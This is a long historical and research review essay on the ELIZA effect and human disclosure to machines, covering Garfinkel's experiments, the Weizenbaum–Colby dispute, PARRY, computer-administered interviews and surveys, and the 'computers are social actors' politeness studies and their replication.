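Harold Garfinkel, the UCLA sociologist who kept those transcripts, founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they do together. Long before ELIZA, he had found that people could make sense of replies unrelated to what they had said. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) draws on his archive to reconstruct this work and his later research on chatbots.

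Garfinkel first tried such an experiment in 1946. In the best-known version, from the late 1950s, he told participants that the aim was to explore alternatives to ordinary psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and the counsellor gave random answers. After each answer, with the microphone off, they described how they interpreted it.

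Participants heard the answers as advice. They often said they had understood immediately what the counsellor meant. When an answer was puzzling, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor "had in mind", or waited for later answers to clarify it. They even found answers to questions they had not asked. Eisenmann and colleagues add that participants were often more satisfied with random answers, but give no figures.

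A random yes or no contains no sympathy and no information about the person's problem, so the participants must have supplied nearly all the meaning themselves. The experiment shows this more clearly than ELIZA could, because ELIZA's replies at least reused the user's words. But the participants believed they were talking to a counsellor, because Garfinkel had told them so, and it was sensible for them to look for a counsellor's reasons in the answers. The experiment does not show that people would search as hard for meaning in answers they knew came from a machine.

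Garfinkel argued that conversation rests on what he called Trust Conditions. Each person assumes that the others are following the same rules and making the same assumption in return, and treats them as competent until they show otherwise. People also let unclear remarks pass, expecting their meaning to become clear later. These habits keep conversation from stalling at every ambiguity.

The habits have limits. For his doctoral research, Garfinkel played people a recording of a rude candidate for medical school, then told them that an expert had rated him among the best. Some changed their account of the candidate to agree with the expert. Others reconsidered their own judgement and also questioned the expert's. Both groups made sense of the contradiction, so an experimenter who looked only at whether people did so would miss that the second group had not simply accepted what they were told.

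### Making conversation fail

Garfinkel saw ELIZA as an opportunity to study the same habits with a partner whose rules he could read. In a 1966 grant proposal he noted that researchers could vary the instructions, the way the text appeared, and whether users believed their partner was a person or a machine. He spent 1967–1968 at Harvard, where he discussed the program with Quarton, McGuire and Lorch.

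In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that one could state exactly what ELIZA did to any piece of text, but that this covered only "one half" of an exchange. To understand what the program was doing, one had to wait for the human user, whom he called "the other violinist". He agreed with Weizenbaum that the program held no mystery, but thought the interesting part was the user's half, which the program's rules could not explain.

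Back at UCLA, Garfinkel and a student, William Korn, wrote conversational scripts for LYRIC, a program designed in 1966 to teach college students physics and mathematics. They tried to make the conversations break down, because Garfinkel thought people's unspoken rules would show most clearly when something violated them. One script replied "Your what?" when a user typed "my", so a user who mentioned problems with "my mother" would get a ridiculous answer. Two others randomised the replies, much as Garfinkel had randomised the counsellor's.

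Fifteen printouts from 1969 survive. In one, the program prompted Garfinkel to say what was on his mind, and he typed only hesitations. To "Uh" it replied "PLEASE ELABORATE". To "Well", followed by a row of dots, it replied "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." When he typed that he knew what he wanted to say and then paused again, it replied that its opinion wasn't important and printed "MACHINE DOWN". In another session, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song until it printed a message excusing itself because it had to return control to its supervisor.

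These sessions show clearly how a program can produce claims of understanding when there is nothing to understand. They are less useful as evidence about users, because the people typing were the experimenters, who knew the scripts and wanted them to fail, and because Garfinkel did not spell out what he had learned. On one printout he noted a difference between having a conversation for the first time and reading the finished transcript. Someone reading it afterwards can easily see that a reply was empty and may wonder how anyone took it seriously, but the user had to respond before knowing what would come next. The tests probably stopped when a funding application failed, and Garfinkel never published the work.

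### Delusion or ordinary competence

Eisenmann and colleagues contrast Garfinkel's view with Weizenbaum's 1976 claim that ELIZA induced delusions. They argue that users were applying normal social skills and that the meaning they produced with ELIZA was an achievement rather than an illusion.

Garfinkel had defended the general principle in 1964, in an argument with other sociologists about witches. Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should help correct the belief. Garfinkel replied that sociologists' job was to explain in detail how people's practices make witches real and consequential for them. Talcott Parsons raised the example of a stick that looks bent in water. Eisenmann and colleagues answer on Garfinkel's behalf that physicists, too, need shared practices to establish that the bend is an illusion.

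Garfinkel's approach works well for the meaning of a conversation. Someone who types about their father and arrives at a new thought has had that thought, however little the program contributed. The approach works less well for the belief that the program understood the thought, which is a claim about the program that anyone with the script can check. A user's belief that ELIZA understands can result from ordinary skills and still be false.

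Shrager accepts that ELIZA produced an illusion, but compares it to stage magic, which relies on the same constant interpretation that people use for everything else. On this view, misinterpretation is common and usually easy to correct. *Beyond humanism* objects to the idea of delusion because most companion and mental health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and people form relationships with them anyway. This is a good objection to the claim that users mistake a chatbot for a person, but someone who knows they are talking to a program can still overestimate how much it understands.

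Weizenbaum's 1967 theory is close to Garfinkel's. In both, the user supplies most of the meaning and stops doing so when the conversation goes badly enough. The later word "delusional" fits the 1967 theory poorly, because a clinical delusion persists despite contrary evidence, and Weizenbaum had described an impression that such evidence eventually destroys.

### The dispute with Colby

Weizenbaum's tone changed partly because of how psychiatrists reacted. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford, had advised him on the programming tools Weizenbaum used to build ELIZA. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues described their own conversational program in *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*. They wrote that it was not ready for clinical use, but argued that if the method proved beneficial, hospitals short of therapists could make it widely available, and a shared computer could handle several hundred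 patients an hour.

Colby expected therapists to remain and to help design and run the system, no longer limited to treating one patient at a time. He thought a program could do part of their work because he regarded a therapist as someone who processes information and makes decisions according to rules, to reach short-term and long-term goals. If that is right, a computer could in principle follow the same rules. For the argument to hold, the patient must benefit from the program but need not have any illusion about it.

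At first Weizenbaum objected on technical grounds. In 1967 he wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, and that the unsolved computing problems would postpone Colby's goal "for yet a very long time". He did not call the goal itself wrong. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, quoted by Berry and Ciston, he recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, were "instant converts" at the time and kept urging him to develop ELIZA for their work. Quarton's group was more cautious and helped him resist them.

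In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds. He had thought that anyone helping another person with emotional problems must share in that person's experience of them and come to understand them through empathy. A program that rearranged sentences could not do this, however well it worked. He asked what psychiatrists who proposed automated therapy thought they were doing when they treated a patient. He believed their enthusiasm reflected their poor view of their own profession more than what computers could do.

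This seems to conflict with Weizenbaum's earlier argument that understanding is relative to a purpose. If the purpose of therapy is to relieve distress, a program whose patients recovered would understand them well enough. But in 1967 he had also allowed that someone might judge a machine incapable of understanding certain ideas because they relate to objectives that are inappropriate for machines. In 1976 he made that judgement about therapy himself.

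Colby and Weizenbaum therefore disagreed about what help means as well as about ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought that help includes being understood by another person, so evidence that patients improved would have supported Colby without answering Weizenbaum's objection. If patients had not improved, Colby's proposal would have failed, but this would not have shown that Weizenbaum was right about empathy. In 1966 Colby did not yet have the results his case depended on.

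*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum: people wanted private conversations with it, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed that it had solved the problem of understanding natural language. He presented all three as signs of the same trouble, but only the third is plainly a false belief about what the program could do. He had written in his 1967 paper that a program able to understand language in the most general sense was still out of reach. Wanting a private conversation involves no such mistake, and Colby's proposal for automated therapy was a forecast that might come true.

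The book also blamed an increasingly mechanical view of the world. *Social Interaction with Computers* (Pruijt, 2006) includes this among several explanations. It fits the psychiatrists better than the secretary, because someone who already thinks of a therapist as a processor of information will more readily accept a program as a therapist. It does not explain why a person would want to be left alone while typing.

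### What the evidence of the time could decide

Pruijt calls the published information about ELIZA's effect on its users anecdotal. He finds it hard to believe one story, in which a person sits down at a terminal where ELIZA happens to be running, mistakes it for a link to a colleague and becomes furious at the answers. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, attributes a more specific version to Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at BBN. In this account, a vice president of the company came in at about nine one Saturday morning, hoping to use the computer for a demonstration, found a note on the teletype telling people to type their messages there, and mistook a version of the program for Bobrow. The note makes the coincidence less surprising, but the story still depends on Bobrow's word.

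If the incident happened, it supports Weizenbaum's 1967 theory. The executive would have had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but he blamed his colleague's bad manners and missed the simpler explanation that his colleague was not there.

Much better evidence came from Colby's own laboratory. In the early 1970s his group tested a program that imitated a paranoid patient, later famous as PARRY. *Validation* (1973), a draft chapter on the tests, describes how eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, a person diagnosed with paranoia and the program. The psychiatrists did not learn until afterwards that one of their patients might be a computer model, though some suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. They rated each reply for paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained their ratings aloud on tape.

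The recorded comments show the excuses that Weizenbaum had described. One psychiatrist asked the program, "How do you mean?" and received the nonsensical reply "SHOULDN'T I BE?" He concluded that his question had not worked very well. Later he asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and the program answered, "NO ONE HAS ANY POWER OVER GANGSTERS". He recognised this as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly, and he kept his overall rating of the patient at 9.

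The psychiatrists were experts in interviewing, so technical or social naivety does little to explain why they took the program for a person. They drew reasonable conclusions from what the researchers had told them, so it is not useful to call them deluded. Paranoia could also account for strange replies, much as the role of therapist accounted for ELIZA's ignorance, and an assistant prevented some failures by correcting the psychiatrists' typing errors before the program received their messages. The test therefore shows how people interpret a program in favourable conditions when they think it is a person.

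Along with Garfinkel's counsellor experiments, it makes a strong case that the ELIZA effect can arise from ordinary sense-making. The evidence for delusion was much weaker, and Weizenbaum's best example was his brief remark about subjects who took ELIZA for a human. But the evidence for sense-making came almost entirely from people who believed someone was answering. For users who knew they were typing to a machine, there was little evidence beyond the secretary's request. An experimenter could have given two groups the same script and told only one that it was a program. In 1966, Weizenbaum suggested studying both situations and Garfinkel proposed varying the same belief in his grant application, but neither published such a comparison.

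Sense-making also explains only why ELIZA's replies seemed meaningful, since a person can find a conversation coherent without saying anything private in it. Garfinkel thought the extra work of making sense of ELIZA made users more invested in the conversation, which might encourage them to say more, but he did not measure what they disclosed. Eisenmann and colleagues credit the sociologist Michael Lynch with a simpler possibility, that people may have talked to ELIZA because they knew it was a machine. Psychotherapists need professional rules and institutions to assure patients of privacy, but in the 1960s a user alone at a terminal might have felt assured of it because nobody else was there.

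## 1966–2015: computer interviews and the absence of a human listener

If people confided in ELIZA because they knew it was a machine, they should also confide in a machine that does not seem to understand them. Researchers were already building such machines while Weizenbaum worked on ELIZA, mostly for hospitals, and later built them for surveys. These programs asked questions in a set form and recorded the answers, so they did not need to appear to follow a conversation.

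### Medical questions on a screen

*A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966), published in the same month as the ELIZA paper, described a program that asked patients about their allergies. Warner Slack was training as a neurologist at the University of Wisconsin. His program displayed questions on the screen of a small laboratory computer, and the patient answered by pressing one of four keys. Patients could not type sentences, so the program did not have to interpret language. Each answer affected which questions came next, and the program printed the significant answers as short phrases for immediate use.

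In a trial with 50 patients, the computer collected better past histories than physicians had recorded, but less detail about current asthma. The better histories probably had more to do with thoroughness than with candour, because a program does not skip questions by mistake. Most patients reacted with interest and approval.

Slack (1998), in *Cyber medicine*, recalled the first patient to try the program, an older man recovering from a heart attack. Sitting in a darkened room, the man laughed at some of the program's comments and talked aloud to the machine, both praising and criticising it. Slack was sure the man would never have said such things to a doctor's face. But the man did say them in front of a doctor, because Slack was standing in the same room. The remarks were also about the machine and were not secrets, and Slack published this account more than thirty years later. The story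 is better evidence that a patient could relax while answering a computer's questions than that he would confide in it.

Other researchers used computer interviews for subjects that are harder to discuss. In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues, also at Wisconsin, reported computer interviews with 22 suicidal patients. The program summarised each patient's condition and predicted whether the patient would attempt suicide. The patients preferred the computer interview to talking to a physician. In comparisons, the program was better than clinicians at identifying patients who would attempt suicide and slightly worse at identifying those who would not. Time's *A computer may know*, which described a comparison of 72 cases, gave "a tentative yes" to the question of whether a computer could predict attempts as well as a therapist.

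Accurate predictions do not show that patients told the computer more, because Greist's program also ran their answers through a mathematical model. A human interviewer may also predict less accurately by misinterpreting the answers, even when the patient has held nothing back. *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, by Levine, Ancil and Roberts, covers 102 patients admitted to hospital after self-harm. Each patient had a computer interview and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did, and the patients' personalities affected how the psychiatrist perceived their symptoms.

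A study of drinking gives a more direct comparison of what people were willing to say. Lucas, Mullin and colleagues (1977), in *Psychiatrists and a Computer as Interrogators of Patients with Alcohol-Related Illnesses*, recruited 36 men on their first visits to a specialist alcohol clinic. Two psychiatrists and a computer each interviewed every man to check for 72 predefined signs of an alcohol problem. The three sets of results agreed fairly well, with estimated error rates of 10 to 12% for each interviewer. But the men reported drinking significantly more when the computer asked. The median they reported to the computer was 1.58 kg of pure alcohol a week, about a third higher than the 1.19 kg they reported to one of the psychiatrists.

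A higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but people tend to understate habits that others disapprove of. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites research in which smoking rates were up to nine percentage points lower in surveys than in biological tests. The men at the clinic had an obvious reason to play down their drinking to a psychiatrist, so the computer's figure is probably closer to the truth.

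### Surveys without an interviewer

A psychiatrist differs from a computer in many ways besides being human, such as having a tone of voice and being able to rephrase questions or influence the patient's treatment. A computer and a paper form are easier to compare because neither involves a human listener. If people hold back only because they have to tell another person, they should disclose as much on paper as on a computer.

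Turner, Ku and colleagues reported a large test of this kind in *Science* in 1998. They randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in a 1995 US survey of adolescent males to a paper questionnaire or a computer. The computer played the questions through headphones, and respondents answered with numbered keys. Estimated rates of sex with other males, injecting drug use and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were each at least three times as high in the computer group. That group was also more likely to report several other risky behaviours. POZ's *Say What* quotes lead author Charles Turner as saying that "nobody thought the discrepancy was this large".

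Something other than the lack of a listener must explain the computer's advantage in this study. One possibility is that answers disappear from a computer screen but stay visible on paper to anyone who picks up the form. The headphones also helped respondents who read poorly, although Gnambs and Kaspar found no general benefit from adding sound to computer surveys. The behaviours with the largest increases are also rare, so a few extra admissions or wrong key presses can multiply the estimate.

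A 1996 experiment in St Paul, Minnesota, produced the opposite result. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* reports that 368 adolescents answered questions about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse, some on paper and some on school computers. Those using paper reported more of most behaviours. Among the computer users, those who sat very close to other students reported least. The study attributes these results to the lack of privacy in school computer rooms, where a neighbour can easily read a screen.

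### How large the difference is

In *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, Weisband and Kiesler (1996) combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. They expressed the difference in disclosure between a computer form and the alternative in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. A positive number means people disclosed more on the computer.

| Experiments | Average difference |
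|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.33 |
| Computer compared with face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer compared with paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 |
| Respondent alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.6 a moderate one. Results varied widely between experiments, and the overall average fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers. The difference between being alone and having company could be due to chance, but the much larger gap between interviews and paper forms is consistent with people holding back mainly because another person is asking. The effect was also larger among medical and psychiatric patients, who have more to fear from what others decide about them, though Weisband and Kiesler note that patients may differ from other respondents in many ways.

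The effect shrank over time. It averaged 0.63 in experiments published up to 1982, 0.28 in the next four years and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, then fell significantly in 1992–1994. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted a decline because they thought people who knew little about computers might not realise the risk of telling them things. However, inexperience is a poor explanation of why people were candid with computers. Students were more used to computers than other adults were, yet they showed a larger average effect (0.29 compared with 0.16). Weisband and Kiesler also cite an earlier finding that computer scientists disclosed even more than other people on a computer survey.

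The decline may have had more to do with the forms. Early programs often prevented people from going back to change an answer, so some may have disclosed things they would have erased on paper. Later forms looked more like ordinary questionnaires and may have reminded people that someone would assess their answers. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014), a review, found no difference between paper and computer surveys in how far people tried to look good. It suggests that some of the early effects may never have been real, because older experiments tended to have smaller samples, which more often produce large differences by chance.

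Gnambs and Kaspar reached a different conclusion from a larger body of evidence about behaviour. They analysed 48 samples with about 125,000 participants, all from anonymous surveys that compared paper with computers. On average, the proportion of people who admitted a behaviour was 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper. If 10% of people admit something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer.

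The ratio was highest for sexual behaviour (1.29), followed by drinking, smoking and drug use (1.17). The ratios for delinquency (1.14) and for having been a victim of abuse or having attempted suicide (1.07) were not statistically significant. Among the US samples, the ratio was higher for more sensitive behaviours. It fell from a predicted 1.25 during the 1990s to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Americans were more used to computers in 2005 than in 2000, so familiarity does not seem to remove the effect.

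Research on personality questionnaires has mostly found little or no difference between computers and paper. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, a 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, which focused on how favourably people described themselves, found a small and generally insignificant advantage for computers. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* later put the difference for online questionnaires at 0.01, or practically zero. These findings are compatible with the results for behaviour, because admitting to being untidy or anxious carries much less risk than admitting to using heroin, and people who hide little on paper have little reason to be more candid on a computer.

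Removing the interviewer probably increases disclosure more than introducing the computer does. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an earlier review of seven studies in which people typically reported about 1.3 times as much illicit drug use when they filled in a survey themselves as when an interviewer questioned them. Moving from paper to a computer raised reports of drug, alcohol and tobacco use, taken together, by less than that. These figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable, but they fit Weisband and Kiesler's finding that computers have a much larger advantage over interviewers than over paper.

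### One interviewer, described in two ways

In an experiment published in 2014, Gale Lucas and her colleagues changed only what people believed about the listener, which none of the comparisons above did. Lucas is a social psychologist at the University of Southern California (not the Lucas of the 1977 drinking study). The experiment used a virtual human, an animated character on a screen that interviews people. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues explain that such characters might encourage patients to disclose more if designers make them seem supportive and safe.

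Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* describes an experiment in which researchers brought 239 adults into a laboratory for an interview that simulated an intake appointment at a clinic or hospital. The researchers told half the participants that the interviewer was automated and the other half that a person was controlling it.

The participants who believed they were speaking only to a computer reported significantly less fear of disclosing personal information. They also answered more openly and honestly, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*. Honesty is hard to judge without knowing the truth about someone, so openness is the safer description. Gnambs and Kaspar note that people's answers in the experiment depended on whether they believed a human was observing them, not on whether one actually was.

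When a psychiatrist and a computer interview the same patient, the face, voice and wording change along with the listener. In this experiment, both groups met the same character, and only the description of it differed. Any difference between the groups therefore has to come from what they believed about who was listening. Feeling understood by the character's replies cannot explain the difference unless the description also changed how people interpreted those replies. Neither Weizenbaum nor Garfinkel had published such a comparison for ELIZA.

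The researchers concluded that people answer more honestly because of "the sense that no one is observing or judging". The lower fear of disclosure supports this. But a hidden person speaking through a cartoon-like figure may be more unsettling than a doctor in the same room, so the experiment could exaggerate how much people hold back from an ordinary doctor. According to USC Today, the results give doctors compelling reasons to start using virtual humans to screen patients. That recommendation is weaker because the experiment had no group that spoke to real doctors.

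Making a computer more like a person can also make people disclose less. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Lee Sproull and colleagues in which people answered questions from a computer "counselor", presented either as text or by a talking face on the screen. People revealed less to the face and liked it less, perhaps because it reminded them of a face-to-face interview. But a human image does not always make people feel watched. An unpublished study by Kiesler and two colleagues found that a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people as a real interviewer did.

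Lucas's group later tested its virtual interviewer in the military, where soldiers may fear stigma if they report symptoms. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, ran two studies, the first with 29 active-duty participants. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the interviewer helped people disclose their symptoms and attributes this to the absence of perceived stigma. The explanation is plausible, but a sample of 29 gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

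### Why an answer is not yet a confidence

The early medical programs and the survey computers gave people little reason to feel understood, but people still told them things they kept from human interviewers. Disclosure therefore does not require the ELIZA effect. Most of this evidence favours the explanation that people hold back because they fear being judged, but it doesn't rule out that feeling understood also has an influence, since few of these experiments varied how understanding the listener seemed.

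These studies also asked people to answer questions that researchers had already written. Someone answering a survey about drugs only has to decide whether to tell the truth, while someone who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage has to raise the subject first. Less fear of judgement removes a reason to keep quiet, but it may not be enough to make a person start talking, and a listener who seems to understand might help with that. Believing that the listener is human may also have opposite effects on closeness and openness. It increased closeness in the recent experiment with AI partners but reduced openness in Lucas's.

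The listener's absence was also temporary. Slack's program printed patients' answers for doctors, and survey participants know that researchers will use their responses. Lucas explained her findings by saying that participants felt their responses were "not currently being observed", in an interview reported by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014). People seem to be less inhibited when nobody is there to react, even if somebody will read the answers later. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler warned that if computers give people a false sense of privacy, "the world has discovered an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information", and that marketers and website developers would be drawn to use it. They doubted that rewording the usual warnings would be enough to protect people.

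In the early 1970s, Slack and his brother Charles wrote a program that encouraged people to speak aloud about their emotional problems, according to Harvard Medical School's memorial *Warner Vincent Slack*. The program could not understand speech and chose its prompts from a psychiatric history the person had typed in. Slack called the result "computer-assisted soliloquy". In a controlled study, he showed that talking aloud could reduce anxiety and heart rate more than thinking quietly. People were evidently willing to talk about their troubles to a machine that could not understand them, and some felt better for it. But the study compared talking with silence, so it does not show whether they would have said more to a program that seemed to understand them.

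## 1984–2018: social responses to machines known to be machines

Some of the people Sherry Turkle studied in the late 1970s and early 1980s knew ELIZA well enough to predict what would confuse it. *The Second Self* (Turkle, 1984) drew on six years of fieldwork and many thousands of hours of interviews and observation with children, students, programmers and home computer owners. Turkle described users who made an all-out effort to "psych out" the program and expose it as a "mere machine" (quoted in Wardrip-Fruin, 2008, *EP 2.3*). Many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it or make it "talk nonsense" (quoted in Wardrip-Fruin, 2008).

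Users who shielded ELIZA from hard questions were helping to keep up an illusion, since someone who thinks a program understands has no reason to protect it. They could do this only because they had some idea of how the program worked. Wardrip-Fruin compares them to an audience that willingly suspends disbelief. The illusion was easy to break. If a user typed that ELIZA was going to turn the remark into a question, the program output a question about what made the user think so.

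When Turkle taught courses with Weizenbaum in the 1970s, she thought the students' attitude was "I will talk to this program as if it were a person", so ELIZA seemed to her no more threatening than an interactive diary. By 2007 she suspected that the students had not been pretending and "may just have been happy to talk to a machine".

Research with robots changed Turkle's mind. In a 2001 study, she and her colleagues introduced 30 children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how it tracked movement and imitated behaviour, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Explaining how a machine works therefore need not change how people behave towards it. The children may no longer have thought that Cog had feelings, since children also talk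 to dolls that they know are stuffed with cloth.

### Politeness to a computer

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University thought that adults treat computers socially without pretending and without noticing. Their research programme took its name from a 1994 paper, *Computers Are Social Actors* (CASA). They took well-established findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiments. A First Look, the website of a communication textbook, gives flattery as an example. People like praise from others even when they have not earned it, so Nass had a computer praise some users arbitrarily and criticise others. The users who were praised liked the computer better and rated it as more helpful.

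The best-known experiment concerned politeness. A teacher who asks students "How did I do?" usually gets kinder answers than a colleague who asks them about the teacher. Nass's group tested whether the same holds for a computer that teaches. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the procedure, which the original researchers ran with 30 Stanford undergraduates:

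1. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. Students believed that it chose the facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone received the same ones.
2. It set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. It told every student that 8 answers were correct, and praised its own performance as a tutor.
4. The student rated the sessions on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

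The average rating was 5.6 when the computer asked about itself and 4.5 when the other computer asked. The choice of computer accounted for about 36% of the variation in ratings, which is a very large effect. Students who answered on the same computer also gave more uniform ratings, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. *Are people polite to computers?*, a fuller account, reports the same pattern for computers that used text and for computers that used a voice, with 30 people in each study. The text result is more impressive because the program had no face or name and called itself "this computer", never "I".

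Nass and Byron Reeves explained the result by evolution. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so the brain developed quick reactions to social behaviour and has had no time to develop different ones for machines. On this account, people believe automatically and have to make an effort to disbelieve. Nass's participants were experienced computer users who adamantly denied having been polite to a machine. In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon argued that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain such findings.

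People's denial that they spare a computer's feelings is weak evidence that they do so automatically, since few would admit to it. An experiment by E.-J. Lee (2010) provides better evidence. Her participants liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but they also became suspicious of what it told them. When they had to do another task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared. This fits the idea that discounting what a machine tells them takes people effort.

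If Nass was right, a person can spare a computer's feelings while believing, correctly, that it has none.

### People compared with computers

People may be polite to a computer but less polite than they would be to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, point out that many experiments of this kind had no human comparison group. Shechtman and Horowitz had included one in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They asked 130 students to imagine surviving a plane crash in the desert, rank 12 salvaged items by usefulness, and discuss each item with a partner by typing. The partner's replies came from the same script for every student. Half the students believed the partner was a computer program, and the other half believed it was the student they had just met, now in the next room.

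Shechtman and Horowitz counted remarks about the relationship rather than the task, such as compliments, questions to the partner, hostile comments and personal disclosures ("I'm a vegetarian"). Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to the supposed person and 2.8 to the supposed computer, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. They also wrote longer comments to the supposed person, averaging 35 words compared with 28. Two readers who did not know what each student believed could identify the belief from the transcript in 79% of cases.

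The students did not treat the computer as they treated a person, but they did make a few such remarks to it, which is consistent with the weaker claim that people carry over some of their social habits. The count combines disclosures with compliments and insults, and it includes disclosures as mild as mentioning a diet. The result therefore does not contradict the finding by Gale Lucas's group that people fear disclosure less when they think only a computer is listening. Someone may chat more freely with a person but reveal the most sensitive facts only to a machine.

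Aharoni and Fridlund gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview with ten recorded questions, in a voice so distorted that it could have been human or synthetic. Students who believed the interviewer was human smiled on about 13% of questions, compared with 8% among those who believed it was a computer, and filled silences on 47%, compared with 28%. But the two groups did not detectably differ in their opinions of the interviewer or the emotions they reported. In both groups, students who got the job found the interviewer more likeable than rejected students did.

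The computer's verdict affected how students felt about it, but they tried less hard to impress it. Both findings are tentative because each group had only 20 people. The reduced effort is what we would expect from the fear-of-judgement explanation. It is harder to explain under CASA, because a job interviewer has power over the applicant and should strongly trigger social habits.

### The failed replication

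A 2022 replication of the politeness experiment did not reproduce its results. Heyselaar ran it at Radboud University in the Netherlands with 132 participants, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the computer they were rating or on a different one, and the ratings given on the same computer were no more uniform than the others.

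Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for word processing and email, and had probably never seen one praise itself. Other social machines seem to lose their appeal with use. Children learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching at first, but not after three weeks. In another three-week study, people rated the chatbot Mitsuku lower on intimacy and likeability with each conversation.

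Novelty does not fully explain people's social responses to machines. Heyselaar's list of successful variations on the CASA experiments includes two from 2018 and 2019 that used smartphones, which were no longer new. The original result may also have been exaggerated, because groups of ten often differ a great deal by chance. The failure to replicate it in 2022 therefore cannot show whether the effect had faded or had never been so large.

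Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected. If so, participants may have been polite to both machines because they thought the first could receive what they entered on the second. The ratings give this some support, since both groups in 2022 gave about the same rating as the original study's polite group (5.6), well above that of its franker group (4.5). But ratings from two countries and three decades apart are hard to compare, and modern students may simply have liked the tutorial more.

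Whatever the reason, the result counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that all people respond this way regardless of experience. *One size fits all?*, a later study with robots, also counts against it. The study reports that people did not show robots the consideration they showed other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a more moderate version of the theory, in which people who deal with machines often develop separate habits for them. They would still behave socially towards machines, but would no longer apply the rules they use with other people.

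Heyselaar suggests that chatbots, too, could lose their social effect within a generation. That is a large extrapolation from a tutoring program whose designers deliberately removed everything that might make it seem like a person.

### When the computer confides first

Politeness makes people less candid, but other social rules, such as reciprocity, might make them more open. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Nass reported that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. People also confide in those who confide in them, and in *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) Moon tested whether they would do the same when a computer disclosed information first.

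Moon's computer disclosed something about itself before asking a personal question. For example, it said that it was rarely used to its full potential, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer did this. They also disclosed more when it began with impersonal topics and moved gradually to intimate ones, as new acquaintances do.

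In a second experiment, participants had such an exchange, did a puzzle on paper, and then looked at 20 products on a screen and said how likely they were to buy them. Half viewed the products on the computer they had confided in, and half used another one. Those in the first group found the computer more attractive and were more inclined to buy. They seem to have become slightly attached to that particular computer, because a good mood from the conversation alone should have left people equally well disposed to either machine.

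Neither of the main explanations for disclosure accounts well for these results. A remark about unused computing power shows no understanding of the listener, and the machine was no less able to judge people after making it. Reciprocity therefore gives people a further reason to confide, and it requires no belief about the program's mind. But the computer's remarks about its own disappointments also gave participants an example of how to answer, and they may have followed that example without feeling that they owed the computer anything.

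Later findings are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) analysed a large number of social conversations between the public and a voice-based program, and found signs of reciprocity there too. These conversations were more natural than a laboratory task, but people who like to talk about themselves may steer a program towards personal topics, which could also explain the pattern. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one chatbot whose disclosures encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose deep disclosures did not create intimacy. Unlike a true statement about processor speed, a chatbot's account of its own heartbreak is invented, and some users may find that off-putting.

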